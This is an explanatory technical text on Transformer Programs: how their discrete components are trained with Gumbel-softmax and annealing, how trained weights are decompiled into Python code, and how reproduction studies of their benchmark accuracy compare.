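The components described so far all turn discrete inputs into discrete outputs. A linear classifier then reads every variable in the residual stream and calculates a score for each possible answer. Its weights can be any real numbers, even in the finished program. In their slides for the paper, Friedman and colleagues describe the model as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier".

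Because categorical variables are one-hot, the classifier just adds table entries. For the final a in `a1b2b2a`, it adds four weights for each possible answer: one each for the token a, position 7, the copying head's output of 2 and the matching head's output of 1. It then outputs the answer with the highest total.

The classifier multiplies the count in a numerical variable by a weight. In a program that Lee and colleagues examined, one head's count has a weight of about −4.06 for a particular answer, so a count of two lowers that answer's score by about 8.13.

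A component need not determine the answer on its own, because the classifier adds up contributions from all the variables. For example, one of Friedman and colleagues' programs performs double histogram, the task of counting how many distinct tokens share a frequency. A numerical head counts how often each token occurs, and a feed-forward module returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 if it is higher. The classifier uses the 0 to raise the scores of the answers 1 and 2 and to lower those of larger answers. This is sensible because the input has at most eight tokens, so a token that occurs many times leaves little room for others that occur equally often. But this is only a tendency, and the answer also depends on the other variables.

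To understand why the program gave a certain answer, a reader has to look at the weights as well as the code. The weights are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer because each applies to a named variable and usually to a particular value, but they are still real numbers fitted to the training data.

### What the design leaves out

Friedman and colleagues left out some of RASP's operations. They say the network could support these operations, but the resulting programs would be longer or harder to read.

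The most noticeable omission is predicates that match one query value with several key values, such as "less than", which matches a number with every smaller number. RASP programs use "less than" to sort, because if all the tokens are different, the number of smaller tokens gives a token's place in the sorted order. In a Transformer Program, each row of the predicate matrix has only one 1, so a single head can't apply this rule. A feed-forward module can test whether one variable is smaller than another, but only if both are at the same position.

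Lee and colleagues ran into this limitation when they wrote a program by hand for the most-frequent task. Ties in that task go to the token that appears first. An attention head can test whether two positions are equal but can't directly test which comes first, so Lee and colleagues put the comparison into a large lookup table. They don't claim that their construction is the smallest possible.

Allowing several 1s per row would be easy. For eight values, a "less than" matrix would have 28 of them, whereas the standard matrix has eight. The number of possible matrices would increase from 8⁸, about 17 million, to 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion. Friedman and colleagues trained some models this way in preliminary experiments. The models performed similarly, but their programs were harder to understand.

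The design also leaves out score-based attention, in which a head ranks the matching positions and attends to the one with the highest score. RASP has an extension for this called `select_best`, which would be useful for brackets because a head could attend to the most recent opening bracket at the same nesting depth. A Transformer Program ranks matches only by distance, so if position i attends to position j, a reader knows that j is the nearest match, or that nothing matched and j is the first token. With learned scores, the code would have to give an order of all the keys for each query value. With eight keys, each query value would need one of 40,320 possible orders instead of one of eight keys.

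Finally, numerical variables in RASP can have any value, while those in a Transformer Program are either the constant 1 or the output of a numerical head. Friedman and colleagues could have let the network learn other numbers as inputs, such as a separate weight for each token, but sums of arbitrary numbers don't stay within a short list of whole numbers. It might then be impossible to list every input a feed-forward module could receive, which is necessary to replace the module with a table.

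## How can discrete choices be trained by gradient descent?

Training a Transformer Program requires finding the right setting for every gate and predicate matrix. Gradient descent can't do this with the simplest method, which is to give every option a trainable score and always use the highest-scoring one. A slight change in a score would almost never change the error, so the gradient would almost always be zero.

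Suppose a gate scores the token at 0.5, the position at 0.3 and an earlier head's output at 0.2. Raising the position's score to 0.31 still leaves the token with the highest score, so the gate's output and the error stay the same and the gradient is zero. The output changes only when the position's score overtakes the token's. It then jumps from one one-hot vector to another, so the gradient is undefined at that point.

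TerpreT's gradient-descent solver avoided this by running all the options and averaging the results. Friedman and colleagues also blend the options during training, but first add random noise to the scores.

### The Gumbel-softmax

The method starts from a trick for drawing one option at random with given probabilities. For each option j with probability π_j, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and calculate g_j = −log(−log u), which statisticians call Gumbel noise. Then add the noise to the logarithm of the probability and take the option with the highest total:

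```
choice = argmax_j (log π_j + g_j)
```

An option with a probability of 0.5 wins exactly half of such draws on average. The argmax still has no useful gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax whose sharpness depends on a temperature τ:

```
y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)
```

For the gate above, suppose the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The last three columns give the weight of each option at three temperatures:

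| Option | Probability | Noise | Total | τ = 3 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Position | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Head output | 0.2 | 0.37 | −1.24 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 3, the gate passes on a mixture of all three variables. At 0.1, it passes on the position almost alone.

The position wins this draw even though the token is more probable. Without noise, the token would get a weight of 0.99 in every training step at a temperature of 0.1, so the network would hardly ever use the position. Noise lets the position win 30% of the draws, and if the error is lower in those steps, training can raise the position's probability.

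The noise doesn't depend on the scores, so once it is drawn, the training procedure can treat it as a constant and calculate how each weight responds to each score. An option's weight y changes with its own score at a rate of y(1 − y)/τ. For the position in this draw, the rate is 0.08 at a temperature of 3 and 0.23 at 1, but less than 0.0001 at 0.1. At low temperatures, a clear winner therefore gets almost no gradient, much as with the argmax. When two options are nearly tied, the gradient can instead become too large. If each has a weight of 0.5, the rate is 0.25/τ, which is 25 at a temperature of 0.01.

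At high temperatures, the gradients are usable, but they train a blend of choices that no discrete program can run. Lowering the temperature makes the choices nearly discrete, but then they are hard to improve by gradient descent. The usual compromise is annealing, starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it.

### The objective and the published recipe

Friedman and colleagues train a probability distribution over whole programs. They minimise the expected loss of a program drawn from it, which they estimate from a few samples:

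```
loss(Φ) = E_{θ ~ p(θ|Φ)} [ mean over (w, y) of −log p(y | w; θ) ]
        ≈ (1/S) Σ_s  mean over (w, y) of −log p(y | w; θ_s)
```

Here θ is one complete set of discrete choices, Φ contains the scores that set their probabilities, w is an input, y is the correct output and S is the number of programs sampled per training step. The choices are independent, so p(θ|Φ) is a product of separate distributions. The two-layer model for letters and numbers has 26 choices (six gates and 20 predicate rows) and 215 scores.

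In principle, this objective favours putting all the probability on a single program. If half the probability is on a program with a loss of 0.2 and half on one with a loss of 1.0, the expected loss is 0.6. Moving all the probability to the better program lowers it to 0.2. However, this reasoning applies only when each sample is a real program. At high temperatures each sample is a blend of programs, and a blend can have a lower loss than any of the programs in it.

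Hard attention needs a relaxation too, because it takes the argmax over positions. During training, Friedman and colleagues apply the Gumbel-softmax to the attention scores, so a position reads from a mixture of other positions.

Their recipe for the synthetic benchmark is as follows:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Data | 16,000 training, 2,000 validation and 2,000 test inputs |
| Length of training | 250 epochs (passes through the training data) |
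| Batch size | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.05, with the Adam optimiser |
| Programs sampled per step | 1 |
| Temperature | 3.0 at the start, 0.01 at the end, lowered geometrically at every step |
| Random seeds | 5, keeping the model with the best validation accuracy |

"Geometrically" means the temperature falls by a constant percentage each epoch, here about 2.3%. It drops below 1 at around epoch 48 and below 0.1 at around epoch 149, so the choices are nearly discrete for the last 40% of training. The learning rate is more than 150 times the 0.0003 the researchers used for ordinary transformers.

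They also searched over two or three layers, four or eight heads and two or four feed-forward modules per layer. They trained each of the eight combinations with five seeds, for a total of 40 runs per task. Each run took 5 to 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

Other architectures in this family use similar schedules. *Weights to Code* (2026), for example, trains its Discrete Transformer with temperature-annealed sampling.

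### Accuracy lost between the soft and hard models

A blend can carry information that a single choice can't. Suppose k is 3, the token has the value 1 and the position has the value 2. A gate with a weight of 0.6 on the token and 0.4 on the position passes on [0 0.6 0.4], and later components can use both values. When the gate keeps only its most likely option, it passes on [0 1 0] and loses the position's value. Components that learned to use the blend may then produce wrong answers.

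Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a discrete program is extracted from a soft model trained to add one- and two-digit numbers. In one 500-epoch run, the soft model's sequence accuracy, the share of problems for which the whole answer is right, reached 90.50% at epoch 71. The program extracted from the weights saved at that epoch got every answer digit right on only 14.16% of 5,000 problems.

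The two figures come from slightly different scoring rules. The soft model's rule was stricter because it also required the unused positions after the answer to be right, so scoring is unlikely to explain the drop. On the researchers' default schedule, the temperature at epoch 71 would still have been about 1.3, high enough for most choices to be mixtures.

Training continued for another 429 epochs as the temperature kept falling, and the run ended at 56.12%, which is 34.38 percentage points below the soft peak. This drop is separate from the loss at extraction, because the weights kept changing during those epochs, whereas the 14.16% came from making the choices discrete while leaving the weights as they were at epoch 71. The further training was still worthwhile, because the final score is about four times that of the program from epoch 71.

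The soft peak was also a poor predictor of which run would end best. Another seed had the highest final score in this set of addition runs, 69.60%, but not the highest soft peak.

Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in the double histogram task. They trained five seeds for 300 epochs on data with a wider range of counts than random sampling provides. Every seed exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy while its choices were still soft. The final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. The average is about 80%, but a researcher who kept only the best seed would report 100%.

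These runs don't show which components cause the problem. Friedman and colleagues set parts of a reversal model by hand and trained the rest. They suspect that attention is harder to optimise than the feed-forward modules.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed both the relaxation and the attention heads. They argue that the Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in local optima and does too little to make the choices sparse. In a sparse choice, most options get a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax never gives.

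Their alternative is sparsemax, which takes the noisy scores, divided by the temperature, and finds the nearest list of non-negative weights that add up to one. For the three-way choice above, this gives the following weights:

| Option | Softmax, τ = 3 | Sparsemax, τ = 3 | Softmax, τ = 1 | Sparsemax, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Position | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1 |
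| Head output | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, sparsemax has already made a discrete choice. But small changes in the scores no longer affect the weights in that draw, so it gives no gradient. Lai-Dang and colleagues therefore start with softmax and move gradually to sparsemax as the temperature falls from τ1 to τ2:

```
α = (τ1 − τ) / (τ1 − τ2)
y = (1 − α) · y_softmax + α · y_sparsemax
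```

An appendix to the paper sets α to 1 above τ1 and to 0 below τ2, which is the wrong way round for the transition the main text describes.

They also changed categorical attention. Each head computes the usual pattern from a predicate matrix and a second pattern from continuous scores, and a gate g mixes them:

```
A = g · A_categorical + (1 − g) · A_score
```

A small network sets g according to how much the categorical pattern differs from a reference pattern, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. A large difference counts as uncertainty and shifts the weight towards the continuous scores. The reference is uniform at the start of training and moves towards a one-hot version of the categorical pattern as the temperature falls. By the end, the reference and the categorical pattern should be almost the same, which would favour the categorical rule.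 Favouring one rule matters for decompiling because a mixture of two attention patterns is not one of the rules in the original framework. The examples of extracted code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print for double histogram contain ordinary predicates.

Their third change makes numerical attention heads add up values that include information about position, some of it learned, instead of plain values such as the constant 1. A head can then distinguish equal values at different positions. But its outputs need not be whole numbers, so the feed-forward modules that take them as input may be impossible to convert into tables.

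Lai-Dang and colleagues compared the full system with their own runs of plain Transformer Programs. They counted lines of code as the number of active operations, such as branches of a predicate and calls to attention functions:

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, adaptive | Lines, plain | Lines, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.74% | 99.99% | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 99.94% | 99.95% | 199 | 189 |
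| Double histogram | 66.78% | 91.81% | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.98% | 99.86% | 945 | 895 |
| Most frequent | 76.44% | 80.80% | 1,334 | 894 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.69% | 99.93% | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Dyck-2 | 97.98% | 98.14% | 1,316 | 1,065 |

The programs are shorter on every task, but accuracy improves substantially on only two. The larger gain, on double histogram, is doubtful because Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for plain Transformer Programs on this task, which is higher than both figures in the table. The baseline may have trained badly, which is plausible because results on double histogram varied so much between seeds in the runs by Lee and colleagues.

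To separate the effects of the three changes, Lai-Dang and colleagues switched them on and off for the most-frequent task:

| Changes in use | Accuracy | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44% | 1,334 |
| Sparsemax transition only | 73.61% | 920 |
| Mixed categorical attention only | 77.34% | 896 |
| Position-aware numerical attention only | 76.26% | 1,028 |
| Both attention changes | 78.62% | 938 |
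| All three | 80.80% | 894 |

On its own, the new relaxation shortened the program by 31% but lowered accuracy by almost three points. It improved accuracy only when combined with the attention changes, by about two points. Each setting has only one accuracy figure, so it is unclear how many of these differences would hold with a different random seed.

Lee and colleagues later implemented the three changes and tested them on the same task, which they call frequency ranking. The plain recipe averaged 81.78% token accuracy over five seeds, and the adaptive version averaged 64.98%. Even the best adaptive seed, at 68.91%, was 12 percentage points below the worst plain one. This suggests that the gains depend on implementation details, but it doesn't refute the original results, because Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and also altered the categorical and numerical embeddings.

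### Other changes to training

Lee and colleagues tried three other remedies. Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for spreading probability over many options, which should make the network settle on one option sooner. A cyclic schedule raises the temperature again after it has fallen, so training has another chance to escape a poor solution. Position coupling gives related tokens, such as digits in the same column of a sum, the same position label, so attention has less to learn.

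| Task | Recipe | Mean token accuracy | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Plain | 91.61% | 89.48–94.22% |
| Addition | Position coupling | 90.87% | 89.46–91.75% |
| Addition | Entropy regularisation, longer training | 93.03% | 90.34–96.98% |
| Frequency ranking | Plain | 81.78% | 80.90–82.40% |
| Frequency ranking | Cyclic temperature | 55.38% | 47.63–59.33% |

Only entropy regularisation improved the average. It raised the scores of the two weakest seeds but lowered the strongest from 94.22% to 92.71%. That recipe also ran for 500 epochs instead of 250 and used more data, so the regularisation may not have caused the improvement. The cyclic schedule, which had three cycles and started at a temperature of 2 instead of 3, did far worse than the plain recipe, but Lee and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data.

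### The same gap in logic gate networks

Differentiable logic gate networks have a similar problem, since each node blends 16 possible gates during training and keeps only one afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the original training method, about half of the nodes had not converged to a single gate by the end of training, and the gap between soft and discrete accuracy grew with network depth.

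The original method blends the gates without noise. Yousefi and colleagues added Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator. With this estimator, each node uses a single gate to compute its output, but the gradient is calculated as if the node had used the blend. This makes the gradient approximate, but every later layer trains on the discrete values it will receive in the finished network. Together, the two changes cut the gap by 98% and reached the original method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster.

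When the researchers removed the straight-through step and kept the noise, the gap was still smaller than with the original method. They explain this by showing that the noise changes what training minimises. For a node with scores z, the expected loss is approximately:

```
expected loss ≈ loss(z / τ) + (π² / 12τ²) · tr(H)
```

Here π is the number 3.14..., and tr(H), the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss curves around the current scores. The second term penalises solutions in sharp valleys, where the small shift from a blend to a single gate could raise the loss a lot. The formula leaves out terms that become large at low temperatures, so it is weakest as a proof at the temperatures below 1 where their networks trained fastest. Their measurements still support the idea, since the estimated curvature fell as they lowered the temperature.

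Each run used a constant temperature, with values from 0.01 to 2 across runs. Final accuracy was between 56% and 58% at all tested temperatures from 0.05 to 1, but 48% at 2. Training speed varied more. At 0.25, training took 440,000 steps to come within 1% of its best accuracy, compared with 918,000 at 1 and 972,000 at 0.01.

Transformer Programs already use Gumbel noise, but the published training method doesn't include the straight-through step. Early in training, later layers therefore learn from blends of options that the final program can't produce. A discrete forward pass would remove this mismatch, but the evidence for this approach comes from image classifiers without attention and may not apply to Transformers.

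Work on logic gates has since moved towards fixing the choices in stages. According to *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), Wang and others freeze each layer once its probabilities stop changing, which lets the later layers adapt to discrete inputs. That paper's own method uses the predicted effect on the task to decide when to fix a gate, because a gate's probability alone doesn't show how much damage removing the other gates would do.

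## How are the trained weights turned into code?

After training, the network still assigns a probability to every option for each choice. Friedman and colleagues first make all the choices discrete, which gives the hard model, and then write each part of that model as Python code. Both steps are deterministic, so the same weights always produce the same program.

### The conversion step by step

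1. For every gate and every row of every predicate matrix, keep the most probable option. Replace the softmax over positions with a choice of the single highest score.
2. Write each attention head as a predicate function, which takes a query value and a key value and returns true or false.
3. Run each feed-forward module on every possible pair of inputs and write the results as a lookup table.
4. After each function, add the library calls that apply it to the whole sequence.
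5. Save the classifier's weights in a separate file, and add code that sums the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

In symbols, the first step takes the maximum-likelihood weights:

```
θ* = argmax_θ p(θ | Φ)
```

The choices are independent, so taking the most probable option for each one gives the most probable program. That program can still have a low probability when there are many choices. The two-layer model for letters and numbers has 26. If the most probable option for each had a probability of 0.9, the program would have a probability of 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. At 0.99 per choice, it would be about 77%.

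A head from a program for sorting shows what the second and fourth steps produce. The input has a start marker at position 0 and an end marker after the last symbol. With slightly shortened names and layout, the code is:

```
def predicate_0_0(position, token):
    if position in {0}:           return token == "3"
    if position in {1, 2}:        return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:  return token == "4"
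    if position in {7}:           return token == "0"
```

pattern_0_0 = select_closest(tokens, positions, predicate_0_0)
attn_0_0    = aggregate(pattern_0_0, tokens)
```

The two numbers in a name give the layer and the component, both counted from zero. The query is the position and the key is the token. `select_closest` picks the nearest match, or the first token if nothing matches, and `aggregate` copies the value from that position. Numerical heads call `select` and `aggregate_sum` instead.

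On the input "241", the head returns 1 at positions 1 and 2, and 4 at position 3. Friedman and colleagues found that the classifier treats a 1 from this head as evidence for the answer 1 at positions 1 and 2, and a 4 as evidence for the answer 4 at positions 3 to 6. The sorted string is "124", so the evidence is right at positions 1 and 3 but wrong at position 2, where other components have to outweigh it.

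Feed-forward modules become functions too. This is the double histogram module that turns a token's count into a 4 or a 0:

```
def num_mlp_0_1(count):
    if count in {0, 1}:  return 4
    return 0
```

The table replaces the neural network inside the module, but the classifier's weights remain. Lee and colleagues print the header of the weight file for one of their histogram programs:

```
feature, value, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
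```

A numerical variable has one row in the file, and a categorical variable has one row for each of its values. Columns 1 to 6 hold the row's contribution to each possible answer. The program reads its list of answers from the file's header, so it can only return answers that have a column. In this case, the columns came from the labels in the training data.

### A circuit for mismatched brackets

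Friedman and colleagues illustrate the conversion with the part of their Dyck-2 program that contains the table of bracket pairs. This circuit detects one kind of error, an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type. In their slides, they summarise its three components as copying the previous token, checking for invalid pairs and passing the result on to later positions.

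The copying head uses the position as both its query and its key. The table returns 13 for the invalid pairs `(}` and `{)`, and the default value, 7, for any pair that includes the start marker. In the second layer, another head searches for a 13 and copies it.

Take an input that begins with `()(}{}`, and assume that each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in the model for letters and numbers. In the last column, T means balanced, P incomplete and F invalid:

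| Position | Bracket | Copying head | Table | Second-layer head: searches for | Second-layer head: attends to | Second-layer head: output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | start | 7 | 13 | 0 (no match) | 7 | P |
| 2 | ) | ( | 0 | 13 | 0 (no match) | 7 | T |
| 3 | ( | ) | 0 | 4 | 0 (no match) | 7 | P |
| 4 | } | ( | 13 | 13 | 0 (no match) | 7 | F |
| 5 | { | } | 0 | 13 | 4 | 13 | F |
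| 6 | } | { | 0 | 13 | 4 | 13 | F |

The mismatch is at position 4, where the classifier can read the 13 directly from the table's output. The last two brackets form a correct pair, and the table gives them the same value as any other correct pair. Only the second-layer head supplies the information that the string was already invalid.

Position 3 is an exception, because there the second-layer head searches for 4 instead of 13. The only earlier position that can hold a 4 is position 2, and it does so only when the string starts with a closing bracket. Such a string is always invalid, so at position 3 the head detects a different error from the one it detects everywhere else. It detects this error for five of the eight possible pairs that start with a closing bracket. As a result, the head does not flag an error at position 3 when the first two brackets are `(}` or `{)`.

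The circuit also misses mismatches between brackets that aren't adjacent. In `({}}`, the last bracket wrongly closes the first one, but the table's input is only `}}`, and it returns 4. The input is the same for `{{}}`, which is balanced, so it also returns 4 there, and other parts of the program must distinguish the two cases.

### Making the code shorter

A direct translation would give each head one branch for every query value and each table one entry for every pair of inputs. Friedman and colleagues shorten the code in several ways without changing its output.

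Query values that match the same key value share one branch. In the sorting head above, eight positions need only four branches. Merging branches this way reduces the second-layer head in the bracket circuit from 16 branches to two. It hardly helps the copying head, which still has 15 branches, because nearly every position matches a different one.

For each table, the code returns the most common output by default and lists only the exceptions. The conversion also checks whether a module reads the same variable twice. Like all the modules, the double histogram module above has two inputs, but both of its gates selected the same count. With counts from 0 to 8, this reduces the table from 81 input combinations to nine. Seven of the nine give 0, so 0 becomes the default and the function needs only one condition.

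Friedman and colleagues also remove branches that no input can reach. For example, a Dyck-2 variable allows 16 values, but the token variable uses only the four brackets and a few markers.

A further step makes the code easier to read by replacing the numbers that represent categorical values with symbols where possible. It identifies the symbols by tracing each variable back to its source. The copying head copies tokens, so its outputs are also tokens, and the code for the bracket table can show `"("` instead of an integer. The table's own outputs can't be traced to tokens, so values like 13 and 7 remain numbers.

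These are the lengths of the best program for each task before and after shortening:

| Task | Lines before | Lines after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Histogram | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sort | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| Most frequent | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Dyck-1 | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |
| Dyck-2 | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |

The line counts include the library functions, and an automatic formatter limits each line to 88 characters. They aren't comparable with Lai-Dang and colleagues' line counts for plain Transformer Programs, because those are counts of active operations in separately trained models.

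The reverse and Dyck-1 programs have the same number of layers, heads and feed-forward modules, but the Dyck-1 program is initially five times as long, probably because its variables have a cardinality of 16 instead of 8, which makes its lookup tables much larger. After shortening, the Dyck-1 program is only 25% longer than the reverse program, so most of the extra code was redundant.

Program length also depends on which model the researchers convert. Friedman and colleagues selected the programs in the table for their accuracy, and the sorting program comes from a model with three layers of eight heads each. They also converted a sorting model with two layers of four heads each, which still exceeded 99% accuracy. Its program has about 300 lines, less than half as many as the one in the table. Larger models produce longer programs. For the most-frequent task, Lee and colleagues extracted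 programs of over 2,000 lines from models with 96 heads and feed-forward modules, compared with 36 for Friedman and colleagues' 666-line program.

### What "exact" covers

Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as functionally identical to the Transformer. This is true of the hard model but not of the soft model, which may be much more accurate than the program extracted from it.

Published accuracy figures can therefore refer to different versions of a model. Lee and colleagues score the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately because they don't assume that all three give the same answers, but their summary of final results mixes versions. For the most-frequent task, they report the soft model's sequence accuracy of 57.60% after improving the training data, but the code they analyse is the extracted program.

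The match between the code and the hard model is also limited to inputs the network was built to handle. If its position variable has eight values, the predicates have branches only for positions 0 to 7, and the network has no one-hot vector for position 8. Neither the code nor the network therefore defines an output for a longer string.

Within those limits, the code gives the exact value of every variable, but the program's last step is still a weighted sum of real numbers. In Friedman and colleagues' best sorting model, the variables have 221 entries in total and the task has eight possible outputs, including markers, so the classifier needs 221 × 8 = 1,768 weights. None of these weights appear in the program's 635 lines. For the input "241", the code of the sorting head shows that position 2 receives misleading evidence for the answer 1. A reader has to look up the weights and add them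 to find out whether the rest of the program outweighs that evidence.

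## Which algorithmic tasks can such models learn?

On short inputs, Transformer Programs learn to copy, count and sort with few errors, but they do badly at addition and at ranking symbols by frequency. Most of the evidence comes from the benchmark tasks of Weiss and colleagues. Several groups have trained models on these tasks, and their results sometimes conflict.

### The original scores

For each task, Friedman and colleagues sampled 20,000 different inputs. In the tasks without brackets, they chose every symbol at random. This works less well for brackets, because half of all random strings begin with a closing bracket, which makes them invalid. They therefore began about half of the bracket inputs with a balanced string and filled the remaining places with random brackets.

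The limit of 8 on length and vocabulary includes special markers. In the version of the benchmark that Lee and colleagues describe, inputs therefore contain up to seven symbols from an alphabet of six for the counting tasks, and up to six symbols from an alphabet of five for sorting and reversing.

The table shows token accuracy, the share of correct output positions, for the best model from the search over sizes and random seeds. The sizes listed are for the models with both kinds of variable. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used only categorical heads and feed-forward modules. "Frequency ranking" is the most-frequent task.

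| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Feed-forward modules per layer | Accuracy | Accuracy, categorical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100.0% | 83.20% |
| Sort | 3 | 8 | 4 | 99.83% | 99.99% |
| Reverse | 3 | 8 | 2 | 99.79% | 99.75% |
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 99.30% | 99.43% |
| Dyck-2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 99.09% | 99.17% |
| Double histogram | 3 | 4 | 2 | 98.40% | 55.89% |
| Frequency ranking | 3 | 8 | 4 | 75.69% | 64.13% |

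Five of the seven models exceed 99% accuracy, and only the one for frequency ranking is far below. Most of the models are larger than necessary. RASP programs for sorting and reversing need two layers with one head each, whereas the best trained models for these tasks have three layers with eight heads each. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the learned solutions may therefore differ a lot from those a person would write.

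Ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks, including versions with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, did better than Transformer Programs on most of them. They did not do better on the two histogram tasks, possibly because a Transformer Program has a built-in counting operation.

### Counting without numerical heads

Categorical heads can't count, so without numerical heads, accuracy fell on the three tasks that depend most on counting. Accuracy stayed above 99% on the other four.

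A categorical head can still detect whether a symbol is unique. It attends to another position with the same symbol, or to its own position if there is none, and copies the position it selects. A feed-forward module then compares the copied position with the current one. If they are equal, the symbol occurs once. Distinguishing two occurrences from three is harder because the network has to collect information from several positions with separate heads and then combine the results two at a time in lookup tables.

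Even this limited test is enough for a model to score well on short strings. In a random string of seven symbols from an alphabet of six, the symbol at a given position occurs once with a probability of 33.5% and twice with a probability of 40.2%. A model that recognises unique symbols and answers 2 everywhere else would therefore get 73.7% of positions right, and more on shorter strings. A score of 83.20% on histogram doesn't require much real counting. Double histogram is harder to do well on this way, because the model has to compare the counts of different symbols.

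The models' success on sorting and the Dyck tasks is more surprising, since RASP programs sort by counting smaller symbols. But a model can also sort a short string with rules of thumb, such as a head that attends to a 1 near the start and a 4 further on. The natural way to check brackets is to count the unmatched ones. The Dyck-2 circuit that detects mismatched neighbours doesn't keep this count, but such checks can still catch many invalid strings.

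### Repeating the experiments

In *Learning Transformer Programs even better* (2024), Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues trained new models at the published sizes and got slightly higher scores on most tasks. They also searched a wider range of sizes, from one to four layers with up to 16 heads and eight feed-forward modules per layer. The best models from this search exceeded 99.6% on every task except frequency ranking. Sorting and histogram both reached 100% with a single layer, and the histogram model had only two heads and two feed-forward modules.

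The score on frequency ranking rose from the published 75.69% to 82.39% with a model of the same size, and Oosterlaar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. A much larger model, with four layers of 16 heads and eight feed-forward modules, reached only 83.14%.

Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, in *Reproduction Blog*, repeated five of the tasks at the published sizes. Their scores for reversing, sorting and histogram were close to the originals, and they got 82.07% on frequency ranking. On double histogram they got 64.11%, compared with 98.40% in the original. They tried again with data sets of 5,000 to 100,000 inputs, and accuracy stayed between 63% and 68%. The plain Transformer Programs of Lai-Dang and colleagues had done about as badly on this task, but Oosterlaar and colleagues got 99.67% at the published size after choosing the best of five runs.

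Oosterlaar and colleagues also introduced the task of adding two numbers with one or two digits each. In a second version, a letter before each digit hints at its place, so digits in the same column have the same letter. For example, they write `31+456` as `b3c1+a4b5c6`. To their surprise, larger models did better without the hints.

Lee and colleagues later found two errors in the program that generated the addition examples. It treated a whole answer, such as 52, as one token instead of two digits, and it allowed only one digit in the second number. The original addition results therefore don't measure performance on the intended task. The hint letters in the corrected data restart from the left in each number, so the same letter can mark different place values. In `a9+a9b9`, which stands for 9 + 99, "a" marks the ones digit of the first number and the tens digit of the second.

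### Token accuracy and complete answers

The scores so far are token accuracies, which give credit for partly correct answers. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, which counts only completely correct answers. They trained models on nine tasks (the original seven and the two versions of addition). With 48 combinations of layers, heads and feed-forward modules for each task and five seeds for each combination, this took 2,160 training runs.

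The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose a model gets each position right with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. For an output with seven positions, the chance of a completely correct answer is:

```
0.95^7 = 0.70
```

In frequency ranking and addition, the difference can be even larger because the answer is often shorter than the input. Filler tokens take up the remaining positions, and the scoring rule for the neural models counts these too. For the input `abbcccc`, the correct ranking is `cba`, followed by four fillers. A model that returns `cca` and four fillers gets six of seven positions right, or 86%, even though its ranking is wrong.

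These are the results for the best models that Lee and colleagues selected. The number of possible inputs follows from the lengths and symbols each task allows:

| Task | Possible inputs | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 335,922 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sort | 19,530 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 19,530 | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Dyck-1 | 32,768 | 99.89% | 98.60% |
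| Dyck-2 | 1.07 billion | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 335,922 | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with hints | 12,100 | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 335,922 | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 12,100 | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The addition model gets about a quarter of the output positions wrong. Each problem has three to five scored positions, so the model makes roughly one error per problem. The errors are spread so evenly that almost every answer contains at least one.

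With hints, token accuracy counts the letters in the answer as well as the digits. The correct output for 9 + 99 is `a1b0c8` and one filler, so a model that got the letters and filler right but all three digits wrong would still score 57%. Hints still raised sequence accuracy, from 2.73% to 39.66%. Oosterlaar and colleagues saw the opposite effect in their larger models before the correction.

On Dyck-2, errors are less evenly spread across strings. If they were independent, a token accuracy of 99.35% over 15 labels would give a sequence accuracy of about 91%, but the model reached 95.75%. Each string with an error has about 2.3 wrong labels on average. This may be because a model that misses the point where a string becomes invalid also mislabels some later positions.

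The number of possible inputs predicts a task's difficulty poorly. Addition has the fewest, fewer even than the 20,000 examples specified in the standard recipe, yet it has the lowest score. The choice of examples does matter, because Lee and colleagues later raised sequence accuracy on addition well above 50% with a different mix of number lengths and other changes. A perfect test score does not guarantee a correct program, since they also found valid inputs on which the highest-scoring histogram and sorting programs fail.

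### What the best run hides

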